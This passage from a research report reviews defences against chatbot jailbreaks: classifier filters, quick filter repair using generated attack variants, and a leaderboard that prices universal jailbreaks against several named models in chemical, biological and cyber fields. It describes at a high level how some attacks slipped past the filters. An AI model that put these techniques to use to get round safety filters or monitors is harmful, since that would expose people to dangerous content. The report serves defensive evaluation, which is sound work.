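This is a better test than most of those on language models described so far because it kept the test techniques out of training, but it was still static. Sharma and colleagues also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the score at which the classifiers block a message, which may have improved the result slightly. The contest tested only the version that survived thousands of hours of attack, which was a different system from the version with few refusals.

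### How much augmentation contributed

One experiment, by Sharma and colleagues, comes close to isolating the effect of augmentation. They varied the number of alterations used in training and measured how many attacks the classifiers caught at a fixed false-alarm rate. More alterations generally helped. They used a fixed set of attacks, though, and did not ask anyone to attack classifiers trained with and without augmentation. The experiment therefore supports the claim that variety improves coverage, but it doesn't measure how much variety slows an adaptive attacker.

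Larger classifiers and more training data also helped. Adding examples from the harmless half of the constitution improved robustness by more than 40%, even though those examples contain no attacks. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry more reliably can block at a lower suspicion score without causing more false alarms, so it catches more attacks.

Training the chatbot itself on successful attacks had worked less well. In early experiments, the protection did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code, so the team turned to separate classifiers.

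### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses that further attacks exposed in the 2025 design. Some attacks scattered a harmful request through a longer text, so the request classifier missed it. Others made the chatbot answer in disguised language that looked harmless when read without the request. Two such attacks also made the chatbot less capable: its score on the hardest part of GPQA fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The difference suggests that an attacker could find a version that reduces capability less.

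Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single one that receives the request and the answer together. To save computation, they then built a two-stage version, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The table counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

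| System | Attackers' queries | Successful attacks | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

Combining the request and the answer seems to have halved the success rate, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the second would still occur about a quarter of the time. The attack times also suggest that the combined classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after an average of 27 hours' work, while the only such attack on the combined classifier took 100 hours.

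Augmentation can't explain this improvement, because both designs used the same kind of synthetic training data. The new classifier was the old request classifier applied to the whole exchange, so any added robustness probably came from the extra context.

The final system adds linear probes, which estimate whether an exchange is harmful from a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations. The probes need almost no extra computation because the chatbot already produces those activations. The system uses about a fortieth of the computation of the single combined classifier, which used about 50% more than the 2025 design. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found an attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

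The two-stage version, without probes, had also survived its bounty programme by that standard. Expert attackers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. When nobody wins a bounty programme, the result may therefore reflect the entrants' skill and tools.

### Repairing the filter after an attack

If attackers eventually find a way through, a developer can try to close the gap quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a filter could learn to block a kind of jailbreak from a single example:

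1. Observe one successful attack of each kind.
2. Ask a language model to write 1,000 similar attacks that pursue other harmful goals.
3. Retrain the request filter on these and on harmless conversations.
4. Adjust the blocking threshold so that the filter refuses no more often than before.

They call the second step jailbreak proliferation and describe it as data augmentation, citing Wei and Zou's EDA paper. They tested it on three chatbots with six kinds of attack. Retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of unseen variants, such as the same trick with a different code, by a factor of more than 15.

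Every variant in the second test belonged to one of the six kinds the filter had trained on. The factor of 15 therefore measures how well the repair works against modified versions of known methods, and the study gives no figure for new kinds of attack.

This study does isolate the effect of augmentation. When the filter was trained only on the observed attacks, repeated to match the size of the augmented dataset, the attacks' average success rate across both tests was 12%. With 1,000 generated variants of each attack, it fell to about 1.3%. Using a better model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

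Two other defences, one that matches text patterns and one that classifies numerical summaries of each request, only halved attack success rates with the same variants. Adding a protective instruction to each prompt worked better than retraining the filter when there were no variants, but hardly improved as variants were added.

These results are static because nobody ran new attacks against the retrained filters. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the method might design attacks to get around it.

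A quick repair shortens the time for which a successful attack works, whereas robustness in advance makes the first successful attack harder to find. Suppose an attacker needs 50 answers and can safely ask for five a day. If the developer notices the attack and retrains the filter within two days, the attacker gets ten answers. If a single answer is enough to cause serious harm, the repair comes too late. Repair also depends on the developer noticing the attack, and Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful answers after sending them.

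Repair can mean taking a model offline. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government barred non-US citizens from using it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after dealing with the jailbreak. Some developers leave known attacks working for longer. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

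### The cost of breaking four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares safeguards at four companies. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into complete attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

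Each attack first had to work on half of eight requests in a field, then on half of another 24. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the field, and Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
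| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. For the other two models, the expert found many more jailbreaks than random search did, mainly by exploiting the same weak points more effectively. Even Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology, so safeguards differed between fields as well as companies.

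The average costs are what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one:

$$\text{cost} = \bar c\,\big[K_1 + \bar s\,(K_2 - K_1)\big] \times \frac{V}{\sum_v w_v} \times r.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the price of one attempt. The attacker tries each of $V$ candidates $K_1 = 8$ times, and the share $\bar s$ that pass this first test go on to a full test of $K_2 = 103$ attempts. The probability that candidate $v$ passes both tests is $w_v$, so the fraction gives the average number of candidates needed to find one that passes both. The factor $r$ is at least 1 and corrects for successes that are near-copies of each other. If an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the first test, one in 50 passes both, and $r = 3$, the cost is $0.02 \times 17.5 \times 50 \times 3 \approx \$53$.

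By this method, breaking Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in the four fields where it failed, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost between $307 and $581. Changing the assumptions changed these figures but never the ranking. Where FAR.AI found no way to break a model, it reports the same lower bound of $14,200 for every model and field, which seems to reflect how much FAR.AI searched more than how strong the model is.

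The automatic judges also missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels. An attack that worked 90% of the time would then score about 69%, below the 75% standard, so the counts for Gemini and Grok are probably too low. Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the two zeros, because people who checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful attacks.

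### What could explain the ranking

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. FAR.AI built its attacks by combining known techniques, and the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues describe are also trained on combinations of known techniques. The leaderboard therefore tests the kind of attack that augmentation is most likely to help against. Generated variants could well have helped the two strongest models by exposing their filters to many such combinations in training.

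But the ranking can't measure that contribution separately. FAR.AI sent requests through each company's public service and scored the final answers, which depend on the chatbot's own safety training and every filter and monitor around it. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. They recommend filters on requests and answers, monitors for the model's reasoning and internal activations, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's rules. Measuring what augmentation adds would require attacking the same system twice, once with filters trained on generated variants and once with filters trained without them.

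The cost estimate counts only the price of queries and leaves out account bans, which are another layer of defense. An attacker who sends hundreds of suspicious requests may lose the account and have to open others, so real attacks could cost more. They could also cost less, since FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The two zeros are therefore compatible with what happened to Anthropic's two-stage classifier, which withstood a contest before experts with automated tools broke it.

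### Tests in late 2026

Newer public tests also rely largely on known techniques. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry benchmark, treats safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, because systems that score alike on the first can score very differently on the second. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines a test of common attack techniques with four existing evaluations, and gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

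Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using attacks from public red-teaming competitions. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons requests was 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker limited to five would succeed at least once about 7% of the time on the first model and 25% on the second. With 50 attempts, the figures would be about 51% and 95%. Banning users after a few flagged requests could therefore protect a model considerably, even if its filter stayed the same.
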